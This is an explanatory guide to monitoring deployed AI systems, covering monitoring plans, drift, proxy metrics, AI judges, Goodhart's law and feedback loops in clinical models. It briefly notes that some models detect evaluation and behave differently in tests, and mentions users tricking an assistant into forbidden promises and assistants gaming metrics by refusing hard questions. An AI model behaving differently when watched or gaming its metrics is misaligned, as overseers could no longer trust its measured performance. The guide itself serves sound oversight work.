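# Choosing what to monitor in a deployed AI system, and combining automated metrics with human review

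## What a monitoring plan is and the terms it uses

Monitoring an AI system means measuring it after an organisation has put it into use, to find out whether it still does its job. A monitoring plan is a written statement of what the organisation measures, how and how often it does so, who looks at the results, and what happens when a result is bad. The provider, which supplies the system, may be a different organisation from the deployer, which puts it to use. For example, a software company might provide a language model that a retailer deploys to answer customers.

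A monitoring plan starts from the system's purpose, which is the task, users and setting the organisation intends it for. Regulators call this the "intended use" or "intended purpose". The same language model can draft advertising copy and summarise patient records. These uses need different plans because an invented detail may be harmless in an advertisement but dangerous in a patient summary.

### Why testing before release is not enough

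Developers commonly test AI systems before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these tests valuable but notes that most take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. It adds that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests.

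The simplest problem is that real inputs differ from test inputs. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the views of a working group hosted by the UK medicines regulator. It gives the hypothetical example of a model that looks for early signs of Alzheimer's disease in recorded speech. The developers trained the model on native English speakers from one region. When it is used nationally, it receives many other accents and dialects and starts to flag healthy patients as impaired. Testing it on more recordings from the original region would not have revealed this problem.

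Conditions also change, sometimes because of people who have nothing to do with the AI. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a real case from breast screening, in which a software update to the mammography equipment subtly altered the images. The recall rate, the share of women called back for further examination, tripled even though the AI model had not changed.

Chance also affects a model's output. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most probable token, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. In practice it may not, because of how graphics processors run calculations in parallel. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several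 models on different processors and with different numbers of simultaneous requests. The hardware effects were negligible for tokens whose probability was close to 0 or 1 but substantial for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Longer answers were affected more because they contain more tokens.

A model's success rate over many answers can be quite stable even when its answers to the same question vary. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 write test cases for the same 43 software requirements three times. The overall success rate stayed near 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements. A single good answer during testing is therefore weak evidence about the next answer to the same question, which is one reason monitoring plans mostly track rates.

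### A system that runs well and answers wrongly

Suppose a retailer uses an AI assistant to answer questions about refunds. On 1 March the retailer shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, but nobody updates the document the assistant uses for its answers. On 2 March customers ask how long they have to return a coat. The assistant replies politely and within a second, but gives the old period of 30 days.

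An engineer watching the servers would see nothing wrong. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running large services, recommends four basic measurements: latency (how long a request takes), traffic, errors, and saturation (how full the system is). The refund assistant's latency, traffic and saturation are all normal, and so is its error count if that includes only requests that fail outright. Google also counts a technically successful response with the wrong content as an error, but warns that only an end-to-end test of the system can detect it. Here, a person or an automated check has to compare the answer with the refund policy.

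### The parts of a plan

The refund assistant can serve to show what a plan contains. The figures below are invented.

| Part | What it settles | Entry for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | Which quantity to track | Share of refund answers that match the policy in force |
| Data source | Where the numbers come from | Conversation transcripts and the current policy text |
| Reference value | What counts as normal | 97%, from the first month of use |
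| Threshold | The value at which action begins | Below 94% in any week |
| Frequency | How often to measure | Weekly, and on the day of any policy change |
| Person responsible | Who looks and decides | Head of customer service |
| Action | What happens next | Send refund questions to staff, correct the source document, contact customers who got wrong answers |

A variable is any quantity the organisation tracks under the plan. A metric is a variable with a fixed rule for computing it. "Answer quality", for example, is a variable that becomes a metric once someone writes down how to score it. Without a written rule, two people will probably score it differently.

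Reference values tend to get too little attention. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) note that the same metric can lead to different conclusions under different reference values and thresholds. Suppose a system loses half a percentage point of accuracy every month, and the plan sets off an alarm at a two-point drop. If the plan compares each month with the one before, the alarm will never go off, and after a year the system will be six points worse. If it compares each month with the first, the alarm will go off in the fifth month, when the loss reaches two points.

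Thresholds can also be too sensitive. Google's engineers once set alerts on the average speed of Bigtable, a storage service, but a minority of slow requests dominated that average. The team received so many alerts that it spent much of its time sorting through them and often missed the problems that affected users. The engineers eventually switched off the email alerts and temporarily relaxed the target so they could repair the underlying faults. Google's rule is that every alert urgent enough to interrupt a person should require a response that needs intelligence, since a program can carry out a response that is always the same.

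According to Naveed and colleagues, how often to measure depends on how soon evidence arrives, how severe a failure would be, what the measurement costs, and how much judgement it needs. More frequent measurement isn't necessarily better. A live dashboard, for example, adds little if the outcome of each decision is only known six months later.

### Six categories of variable

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, which they drew from three workshops and a literature review. The last column applies each category to the refund assistant.

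| Category | Question | Example variable |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of refund answers that match the policy in force |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Minutes of downtime per week |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and are its outputs of high quality? | Share of customers who ask the same question again after an answer |
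| Security | Can attackers break or misuse it? | Number of users who trick the assistant into promising a forbidden refund |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and internal rules? | Share of transcripts that the retailer deletes by its privacy deadline |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Difference between groups of customers in how often they wrongly lose a refund |

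Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. For instance, output quality sits under human factors, though most people would also call a poor answer a failure of functionality. The list is more useful for finding omissions than for sorting metrics into categories. A retailer that tracks only downtime and speed can see at once that five rows are empty.

### Ground truth, proxies and drift

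Ground truth is the correct answer or real outcome used to score an output. For the refund assistant, it is the policy in force, which anyone can look up. For a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay, it is known only once the borrower has repaid or defaulted. In medicine, establishing it may require a further examination that most patients never have. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) identifies the scarcity of ground truth as a central difficulty. Clinicians often check performance manually and only occasionally, and the averages they compute can hide a decline in one group of patients.

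When ground truth is slow, expensive or impossible to get, organisations measure a proxy, a variable that stands in for the one they want to know. A retailer might count complaints instead of wrong answers, for example. The proxy is useful as long as it rises and falls with that variable, but it may not. If the system wrongly tells a customer that the refund period is 30 days, the customer has no reason to complain until the retailer refuses the return.

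Data drift and concept drift need different measurements. Data drift is a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, compared with a reference period. Concept drift is a change in which answer is correct for the same input, or formally in $P(y \mid X)$, the distribution of correct answers $y$ given an input $X$. The refund assistant's problem was concept drift, because customers kept asking the same question but the right answer changed from 30 to 14. If the retailer had started selling abroad and customers had started writing in Portuguese, that would have been data drift.

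Definitions of data drift vary slightly. The *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* from the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, limits the term to changes in inputs, as the definition above does. Rotalinti and colleagues also include changes in $P(y)$, such as when a disease becomes more common, and call these target drift.

A program can detect data drift without any correct answers, by comparing this month's inputs with last year's. Data drift is therefore a popular proxy for falling performance, but inputs can change a lot without making the system's answers worse. Concept drift is harder to detect because it may leave the inputs unchanged and appear only when the system's answers are compared with ground truth. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that concept drift, a change in the inputs and a change in how common each outcome is can all produce the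 same fall in accuracy, so measuring the fall does not identify its cause.

### AI judges and their errors

Organisations can rarely afford to have people read every transcript, so many use an AI judge (called "LLM-as-a-judge" in technical papers), a language model that scores another system's outputs against written criteria. For the refund assistant, the retailer would give the judge the refund policy and ask whether each answer agrees with it. If someone gives the judge the old policy, it will pass wrong answers that agree with that policy.

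Two numbers describe how well such a check works. Sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound outputs that it leaves unflagged. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A judge with a sensitivity of 80% flags 40 of them and misses 10. If its specificity is 90%, it also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 sound answers and leaves the other 855 unflagged. In total, it flags 135 answers, or 13.5%, although only 5% are wrong, and fewer than a third of its flags are correct. The share of flagged outputs is therefore a poor proxy for the share of faulty ones in this example.

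The flagged answers alone are not enough to calculate the sensitivity, because the 10 missed faults are among the 865 unflagged answers. Finding them requires a random audit, in which people read outputs selected at random, whether or not an automated check flagged them.

### Human review and approval of each output

In human review, people judge a system by inspecting its outputs after they have been used. A random audit is one form of human review. Approval is different because a person checks each output before anyone uses it. If a system writes letters, for example, an approver must decide whether each letter should go out, while a reviewer can estimate how often the letters are wrong from a sample.

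Two radiology products in the FDA's glossary show why the difference matters. One marks a possible abnormality on an image for a radiologist to consider. The radiologist looks at every image, but this may not be enough to monitor the product, because the radiologist is there to diagnose the patient and may keep no record of how often the product was wrong. The other product identifies normal X-rays and writes the reports without a radiologist. Nobody approves these reports, so unless the hospital arranges human review, no person may ever check them.

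Approval does yield one useful variable, the override rate, which is how often the people using a system reject or change its output. A low rate may mean that the outputs are good or that users have stopped checking them. Rotalinti and colleagues give an Alzheimer's example in which some clinicians trust the model even when standard memory tests contradict it, which would keep the override rate low.

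The common phrase "human in the loop" blurs this distinction. The FDA defines it broadly, as people interacting with a model to improve its accuracy and users' trust, while a participant in NIST's workshops used it for people who label outputs. "Human review" and "approval" are less ambiguous.

### Earlier practice in software and banking

Monitoring of deployed software predates language models. Rao and colleagues note that by 2008 software companies were converging on DevOps, which builds testing and monitoring into the whole life of a program, and that a version for machine learning, MLOps, followed. They also caution that these tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems need.

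Banks have monitored models for longer. Credit scoring models date from the 1940s or earlier, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, issued a bulletin about them in 1997 (OCC, 1997). It told banks to recheck the models regularly, review tracking reports, look at how overridden decisions turned out, and act when performance deteriorated. These steps cover most parts of a modern monitoring plan. The bulletin stayed in force until April 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and a third regulator, replaced it. The new guidance still includes comparing model outputs with real outcomes, which it calls "outcomes analysis". It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps, on the grounds that both are new and changing fast.

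### Kinds of evidence about monitoring

Several kinds of evidence help show which monitoring plans work, and one kind can't replace another. Theory can establish what follows from stated assumptions, such as how many outputs people must read to estimate an error rate to a given precision. In a controlled experiment, researchers know which outputs are faulty, often because they planted the faults, so they can measure sensitivity and specificity directly. But those faults may not resemble the ones that occur in practice.

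Studies of systems in use avoid that problem, but researchers can never be sure which faults everyone missed. Such studies are also scarce. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report an offline or controlled one, and nine report an evaluation in live production. Most of the 45 are websites of companies that sell or distribute the tools.

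An incident report can prove that a failure is possible and often shows which variable, if monitored, would have revealed it, but it doesn't show how common the failure is. Official requirements and published plans show what organisations must do or intend to do. Surveys of practice describe what organisations actually do, but they depend on honest and well-informed answers and seldom test whether the monitoring found anything.

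## Deriving the variables from the system's purpose

Software engineers had to choose what to measure decades before anyone deployed a language model. In *Linking Software Development and Business Strategy Through Measurement*, Basili, Heidrich and colleagues (2010) write that measurement programmes usually go wrong when the organisation collects too much data, collects the wrong data, or never properly analyses what it has. Developers and managers then stop trusting the metrics, and the programme often fails.

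They build on Goal-Question-Metric (GQM), a method that researchers at the University of Maryland developed in 1984. An organisation states a goal, writes down questions whose answers would show whether it has met the goal, and picks metrics to answer them. It needs the questions because goals are vague. Basili (1985) points out in *Quantitative Evaluation of Software Methodology* that a word like "quality" means different things to different people, and that a goal is only as well defined as the questions it leads to.

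*Technology Package for the Goal Question Metric Paradigm* (Differding, Hoisl and Lott, 1996) gives a template for goals with five blanks: what to analyse, for what purpose, with respect to which quality, from whose point of view, and in what setting. A local council with an AI assistant might write: "Analyse the assistant's answers, for the purpose of control, with respect to correctness, from the point of view of a tenant, on the council's public website." Replacing "a tenant" with "the finance director" would probably change the questions from missed claims to overpayments.

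Differding and colleagues also insist that organisations derive metrics from their goals and not invent goals to suit the metrics they already have. This rule is tempting to break with AI systems, because the software already logs response times, message lengths and costs.

Two other fields fill gaps in GQM. Engineers of self-driving cars tie each safety metric to a claim that it could refute, and social scientists test whether a metric measures what its name suggests. Combining the three gives a procedure in six steps:

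1. State the system's purpose as claims that could prove false.
2. For each claim, list the ways it could fail and the people each failure would harm.
3. Choose a quantity that would reveal the failure.
4. Work out how soon anyone could observe that quantity.
5. If that is too late, pick a proxy and test whether it follows the quantity.
6. Add a second variable that would get worse if someone improved the first by cheating.

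### Claims that could prove false

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to write a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a given use in a given environment. Developers attach "safety performance indicators" to the claims in this argument. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a metric paired with a threshold and a claim. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim has proved false and the developers must revise their argument.

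Many popular metrics don't meet this definition. Smooth cornering makes a self-driving taxi more pleasant, but Koopman and Kane would not count it as a safety indicator unless a safety claim depended on it. Knowing that one camera misses 1% of objects is also uninformative until someone has worked out how many misses the car's other sensors can make up for.

An indicator also needs an exposure, the length of time or number of events over which to apply the threshold, as *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) explains. Exposure matters most for rare faults. Suppose a safety case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres. When a car has such an incident, that incident may be the one allowed, and developers can tell whether incidents are too frequent only from the record of the whole fleet.

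For the council's assistant, "helps residents with their questions" is a poor claim because no observation could clearly refute it. "At least 98% of answers about eligibility match the rules in force, in every month" is better because it specifies a metric, a threshold and an exposure, and a single month below 98% would refute it.

A good indicator value is weaker evidence than a bad one. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) stresses that a claim can be false while its indicator looks fine, since no indicator catches every violation. The paper suggests monitoring the indicators themselves, for instance by counting losses without any earlier warning from a lower-level indicator. The council could do the same with serious complaints. If a tenant wins an appeal over wrong advice and every variable in the plan looked normal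 that month, the plan has a gap.

The list of failures in step 2 depends on who writes it. Differding and colleagues want the people whose viewpoint the goal adopts to play a large part in defining that goal. In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) describe how a team measuring demeaning text might list patterns such as comparing a group to animals but leave out calling disabled people "inspirational", an omission disabled people could point out. A council that asks only its software team how the assistant might fail will probably hear about outages and slow answers, while a housing adviser will know which rules tenants most often misunderstand.

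### One model, three uses

Suppose the council uses one language model for three jobs in its housing benefit office, which helps tenants on low incomes pay their rent. The model answers the public's questions on the website, drafts letters that caseworkers edit and send, and sorts incoming post into urgent and routine piles. The table shows the six steps for each use, with invented figures.

| | Answers the public's questions | Drafts letters that caseworkers edit | Sorts incoming post by urgency |
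|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | At least 98% of answers about eligibility match the rules in force each month | At most 1 in 200 letters sent each month has a wrong amount, date or reason | At least 99% of urgent letters each month reach a caseworker the same day |
| Failure | The assistant tells an eligible tenant not to apply | A wrong repayment figure survives editing | An eviction notice lands in the routine pile |
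| Who suffers | A tenant who goes without the benefit | A claimant who repays money they do not owe | A tenant who may lose their home |
| Revealing quantity | Share of eligible people wrongly turned away | Share of sent letters with such an error | Share of urgent letters sorted as routine |
| When observable | Perhaps never | Weeks later, if the claimant disputes the letter | Days later, when someone opens the letter |
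| Proxy | Share of sampled answers that a benefits officer marks wrong | Share of figures in sent letters that differ from the case file | Share of urgent letters in a daily sample of the routine pile |
| Second variable | Share of questions the assistant declines to answer | Share of letters that omit a figure the claimant needs | Share of all post sorted as urgent |

The variables differ mostly because the errors reach different people. A caseworker has a chance to delete a rule the model invented in a draft letter, but a tenant who reads the same invented rule on the website may give up on a valid claim. That tenant will probably never complain, so the council has to look for wrong answers itself.

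Sorting the post needs another set of variables because urgent letters are rare, which makes overall accuracy nearly worthless. Suppose 2,000 letters arrive in a week and 20 are urgent. A system that put every letter in the routine pile would be 99% accurate, yet it would miss every urgent letter, including any eviction notices.

A hospital had a similar problem with a model that predicted which heart failure patients would be readmitted. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), describes how the data science team checked the model's AUC, which measures how reliably it ranks patients who are readmitted above those who are not. The AUC exceeded the usual standard. The oversight committee then asked how often the model was right when it flagged a patient as high-risk, and learned that it was wrong most of the time. Nurses and doctors act on these flags rather than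 on the ranking that AUC measures. IHI warns that if they receive ten alerts in a week and only one or two of those patients return, they will soon ignore the alerts.

The council can't measure one entry in the website column, the share of eligible people wrongly turned away. Basili recommends writing such quantities into the plan anyway. For example, to know how well a method prevents software errors, an engineer would need the number of faults over the program's whole life, which nobody knows during development. Listing this number reminds readers that the metrics they have are incomplete.

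### How to test a proxy

All three uses depend on proxies because the quantities that matter can be measured only late or not at all. Safety engineers distinguish lagging indicators, such as collisions, from leading indicators, such as pedestrians that a single sensor failed to detect. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 does not accept a plan that relies only on lagging indicators, since people would have to get hurt before anyone noticed a problem. It also strongly recommends comparing predictions from the leading indicators with later results from the lagging ones. The council could do this by checking whether months with many wrong figures in letters are followed by more disputes.

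Before testing a proxy, an organisation has to decide what the proxy stands for. Wallach and colleagues distinguish between a broad idea, its explicit definition, and the instrument that produces the numbers. "Wrong answer" is a broad idea, and to define it the council has to decide whether an answer counts as wrong if it is accurate but leaves out the application deadline. Benefits officers and tenants' groups can debate that without knowing anything about software.

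*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) then borrows tests from the social sciences. One is whether repeated measurements agree when the thing measured has not changed. The paper cites a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability rarely changes that fast, so the score was probably measuring something else.

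Universal Credit, a British benefits system, failed the same test. It calculated each claimant's monthly income over a one-month window that began when they applied. If an employer paid someone £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall inside one window. The system would then treat £2,000 as the person's monthly wage and cut the benefit. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the developers might have caught this by checking whether the measured income stayed the same whichever day the window began.

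A proxy can also give steady numbers and still be wrong, if something other than the intended quantity affects it. Some US health systems used models to find the patients with the greatest need for extra care, but the models predicted future cost instead of need. Cost depends on access to care as well as need, and Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs. Obermeyer and colleagues investigated one such model, in which only 18% of the patients selected for extra care were Black. Jacobs and Wallach note that the severe racial disparities in US health would suggest the opposite pattern. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared the proxy with something outside the model, the patients' actual health, and found that Black and white patients with the same predicted cost were not equally healthy.

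Agreement with another measurement is reassuring only if that measurement is sound. Jacobs and Wallach discuss tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, using arrests as a proxy for crimes. Two tools built on arrest records would probably give similar results, but both would miss crimes that led to no arrest. Similarly, a council that checks one AI judge against a second learns little if both use the same outdated copy of the rules.

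The council can test a proxy most directly by measuring it alongside the real quantity for a while. Suppose it wants to use complaints as a proxy for wrong answers. Each month for three months, benefits officers read a sample of answers. They find that 2%, then 4%, then 6% are wrong, while the number of complaints is 11, then 10, then 12. The error rate has tripled and complaints have barely changed, so complaints are a bad proxy here. Three months of data can be enough to reject a proxy, though it would be too little to prove that one works.

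Passing these tests once does not make a measurement valid for every use. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and Wallach and colleagues add that organisations must re-examine it whenever they use a measurement in a new context. For example, an AI judge that scores draft letters accurately may score website answers inaccurately. Naveed and colleagues list validating proxies among the six areas where monitoring most needs to improve.

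### Easy measurements and Goodhart's law

Organisations often choose a proxy because the data already exist. Health systems had records of what each patient had cost, but nobody had recorded what each patient needed. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of a hiring tool that uses past salary as a proxy for an employee's quality. Payroll data are plentiful, but they also reflect how well a person negotiated and where they lived.

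Automated counts aren't always more accurate than people's judgement. Basili considers how to measure a programmer's experience with a type of software. Years of experience is an objective measure, but several studies had found it unreliable beyond the first two or three years. A rating by managers and colleagues would probably be more accurate, although it is subjective. Likewise, the council may learn more by having an officer rate 50 answers than by calculating the average length of 50,000 answers.

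The problem gets worse when people have a reason to improve the number. According to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The proxy and the real goal normally move together because doing the job well improves both. When someone's bonus depends on the proxy, they look for any way to improve it, including ways that do nothing for the goal. If the council rewards its web team for fewer complaints, the team could write better answers or move the complaint form to a page that few people visit.

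Basili described a related case in 1985 without using the name. Software companies wanted programmers to write code that other projects could reuse, but judged managers on cost and schedule. Making code reusable takes extra time, so the managers didn't bother. He advised that when we use metrics to motivate people, we should "be sure we want what we are asking for".

People outside the organisation respond to metrics too. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of how predictions change what they predict, mentions borrowers who alter their finances to suit a lender's model until the model no longer works. Software can produce the same effect without anyone intending to cheat. If the council repeatedly rewrites the assistant's instructions and always keeps the version that an AI judge scores highest, it will tend to select versions that score well with that judge, including any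 that exploit its mistakes.

Step 6 is a partial defence. A good way to find the second variable is to look for the easiest way to improve the first without doing the job. On the website, the assistant could refuse every difficult question, so the council tracks refusals. For the post, the model could mark everything urgent. Caseworkers would then find no urgent letters in the routine pile, but the urgent pile would be too large to get through in a day. Tracking the share of all post sorted as urgent would reveal this at once.

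A pair of variables can still fail, because a determined team might find a way to game both, or the two targets can conflict so badly that staff start ignoring one. It helps to keep some checks out of the reward scheme, such as a random audit whose results are used to improve the system but don't affect anyone's pay.

### How a useful system spoils its own score

Some metrics mislead even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a model predicts which hospital patients are about to deteriorate. In one month it flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Its precision, the share of flagged patients who really were in danger, is therefore 40%. But the staff treat all 100 patients and prevent half of the deteriorations, so only 20 patients deteriorate. Anyone who calculates precision from the hospital's records will get 20%, and may conclude that the model has become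 half as good. In fact the model hasn't changed, and the figure is lower because the staff used it to prevent 20 patients from deteriorating.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same pattern for models that predict dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. A doctor who sees a warning may give fluids and hydrocortisone immediately. If the patient's blood pressure then stays up, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

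A short formula shows what else can move the score. Let $p$ be the share of flagged patients who would deteriorate without treatment, $t$ the share of flagged patients whom staff treat, and $e$ the share of deteriorations that treatment prevents. If staff choose among the flagged patients without regard to their risk, then

$$\text{observed precision} = p(1 - te).$$

With $p = 0.4$, $t = 1$ and $e = 0.5$, observed precision is 20%, as above. Suppose the staff grow tired of alerts and treat only half of the flagged patients. Observed precision rises to 30%, which looks better on the dashboard, although ten more of every 100 flagged patients deteriorate. If the model also gets worse that month, so that $p$ falls to 0.27, observed precision returns to about 20%, even though both the model and the staff's response have declined.

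The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a hospital withholds a demanding treatment from patients who a model predicts will do badly. Those patients then do badly, partly because they didn't get the treatment, and the model's predictions look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies which models can cause harm while their measured performance stays steady. It also finds that a decline in a model's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may indicate that the model is doing some good.

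Researchers call a prediction "performative" when making it changes the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* cautions against treating this as merely Goodhart's law under a new name. In the hospital, nobody is trying to improve the score, and it becomes more misleading as the staff do their jobs better.

Retraining can turn a misleading score into a real fault in the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that if developers retrain a model on patients whom treatment saved, the model may learn to rate such patients as low-risk. It may then fail to flag similar patients in future, including some who won't receive the treatment.

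The easiest way to avoid this problem is to score something that the response can't change. The council can judge its post sorting by each letter's contents on arrival, such as whether it included a court date within 14 days. It should not use whether tenants who sent urgent letters lost their homes, because prompt help would make correct decisions look mistaken. Hospitals can't do this for forecasts, because no record from the day of the prediction shows whether a patient would have deteriorated without intervention.

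### Monitoring what would have happened

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) explores how to monitor such forecasts. Its example is a model that predicts whether a patient will make an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, the clinician either books a follow-up appointment for five days later or sends the patient home without one. The aim is to find out how accurate the model would be if all patients received the same treatment. This is a causal question because part of the answer concerns things that didn't happen.

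One solution is to randomise treatment. Suppose a computer gives each of the 100 flagged patients a 20% chance of going untreated. On average, 20 patients go untreated and 8 of them deteriorate. Each untreated patient represents five flagged patients, since $1/0.2 = 5$, so the hospital estimates that 40 of the 100 would have deteriorated without treatment, which matches the true precision of 40%. However, treatment would have saved about four of the patients who deteriorated, and no hospital should accept that harm for a dangerous condition with an effective treatment. Randomisation is easier to defend for an intervention whose benefit is uncertain, such as a follow-up appointment.

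The other solution is to use ordinary records. Clinicians decide freely, and analysts estimate from past decisions how likely each patient was to receive each treatment, then weight the results in the same way. This works only if every kind of patient has some chance of receiving either treatment and the records include everything that affected both the clinician's choice and the patient's outcome. If clinicians treat every flagged patient, there are no untreated flagged patients to weight, and Feng and colleagues warn that this becomes more likely as the model gets more accurate. Analysts also can't confirm from the data that the records include everything they need.

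The authors compare three monitoring criteria, each of which allows for treatment.

| Criterion | When the alarm goes off | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | The share of correct high-risk or low-risk predictions falls below a threshold | Easy to interpret | A decline in one group may not show in the average |
| Accuracy in subgroups | That share falls below a threshold in any chosen group | Finds a decline confined to one of those groups | Needs more data beforehand, and someone must choose the right groups |
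| Over-confidence | In any group, predicted risks are more extreme than real risks by more than a set margin | Needs no weighting | Harder to interpret, and may go off because the model was poorly adjusted from the start |

The over-confidence criterion needs a model that predicts each patient's risk separately for each treatment. Suppose the model gives each of the 100 flagged patients a 40% risk without treatment and a 20% risk with it. Staff treat all of them and 20 deteriorate, as predicted, so the apparent fall in precision is no longer a problem. If 30 had deteriorated, the 20% prediction would have been too confident, and the hospital would have reason to investigate.

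Feng and colleagues tested the criteria on simulated patients. They introduced a sudden change after 500 patients and varied its size, the group it affected and whether it concerned patients with or without a follow-up. They also included a naive monitor that used raw outcomes, and its performance was erratic. It gave the fastest warning when the change affected everyone, but only because measured precision had already dropped when clinicians began acting on the predictions. In other settings it was among the slowest.

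Of the methods that allowed for treatment, the over-confidence criterion consistently detected the change best. Randomisation sped up detection when the change concerned patients who received a follow-up, but slowed it when the change concerned patients who did not, because clinicians already sent most patients home without one. The paper concludes that monitoring over-confidence with ordinary records would be reasonable for this model. It advises other organisations to run their own simulations, since results depend on how closely clinicians follow the model and on the kind of change.

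Few councils or hospitals have the statisticians for this. A more modest first step is to check whether predictions are changing outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) presents a test in which an organisation sets aside a batch of cases, intervenes in them, and gets a yes or no answer. If the answer is no, ordinary precision is good enough. The organisation can repeat the test after a set number of cases, in case the situation changes.

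An organisation can also measure the benefit it deployed the system to achieve. IHI recommends tracking whether readmissions or deaths fall, alongside the model's accuracy and whether clinicians use it. This takes a lot of work, and a fall may have other causes, but successful treatment at least counts in the system's favour.

### Monitoring by capability or by use

Doing all of this for every use takes effort, and a large hospital may have hundreds of uses. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should organise their monitoring around capabilities rather than individual uses. Capabilities are general abilities that many uses share, such as summarising, translating or extracting facts from documents.

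Developers trained older medical AI models for one task, such as predicting sepsis, on data from a particular group of patients. A model would probably get worse as the patients changed, so it made sense to monitor each model on its own task. A general language model that writes discharge summaries at one hospital wasn't trained specifically for that use, so there is no matching training population to compare with the hospital's current patients. Its performance varies for other reasons, including the wording of instructions, outdated knowledge and the software around it. Many uses of the model rely on the same abilities, so they also share weaknesses, and a change by the supplier may affect all of them at once.

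Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses one model to summarise hospital stays, write up clinic visits and produce discharge instructions for patients. In each use, the model occasionally leaves out information, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital pools the reports, it finds that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, and fixes all three uses by shortening the input.

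Suppose, as an invented example, that staff check 200 outputs a week from each of three uses, and that 2% normally have an omission, or four per use. A fault then doubles the number to eight in every use. By chance alone, a use with no new fault would have eight or more omissions in about one week in 20, so eight is weak evidence. Pooling the three uses makes the fault easier to find, because the total rises from 12 to 24, and a total that high would occur by chance in fewer than one week in 500. But pooling makes a fault in only one use harder to find, because the total rises from 12 to just 16, and a total that high would occur by chance in about 15% of weeks.

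The main objection is that harm depends on the use. The council's model uses similar abilities to answer tenants and to draft letters. Suppose staff check 500 of each in a month and find 20 errors in the drafts and 10 in the answers, and the next month those counts are reversed. The pooled error rate is 3% both times, but in the second month twice as many errors reached the public without a caseworker to catch them. Wallach and colleagues' point about context also applies, because a "summarisation" score that works for clinic notes may not work for instructions that a frightened patient has to follow at home.

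Many faults also lie outside the model. The retailer's refund assistant in the previous section gave the wrong return period because of an old document, which would not have affected other uses of the same model. Kellogg and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they say the same fix may not suit every task. Their proposed variables also include how often users edit or accept outputs, which depends on how people work with each tool. They accept that very high-risk uses, such as recommending treatment without a person involved, need their own monitoring, but expect these to be a minority.

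They argue for capability monitoring using an imagined example, and report no trial that compares it with monitoring by use. The argument is strongest for detecting shared causes and weakest for deciding how many errors are acceptable. An organisation can get much of the benefit of both approaches by labelling every fault with the use and the capability involved. The council could then pool faults from letters and answers to look for a common cause, while keeping a stricter threshold for answers that go straight to tenants.

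## When people need to inspect the outputs, and how many to inspect

Human review costs more per output than any automated check, so it makes sense to keep it for work that people do better. Reviewers have four tasks: finding kinds of failure that nobody listed in advance, deciding what counts as a fault, labelling samples so that analysts can correct automated scores, and working out what an alarm means. These tasks require different samples. A reviewer looking for new kinds of fault needs a varied batch, whereas estimating how common faults are requires a random sample.

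The council's housing-benefit assistant can illustrate all four. Assume it has 50,000 conversations a month with the public, each containing one answer about eligibility, and that a conversation is faulty if that answer is wrong. All figures about the council are invented.

### Reading to find faults nobody listed

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, describe a reading method they adapted from qualitative social research. A reviewer who knows the subject, such as a benefits officer, reads whole conversations and writes free-form notes about anything that looks wrong. The reviewer then groups the notes by kind of fault and counts each group. At first it's best to note only the earliest fault in each conversation, because one mistake often causes the next. The reviewer stops when further reading reveals no new kinds of fault and doesn't change the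 existing groups.

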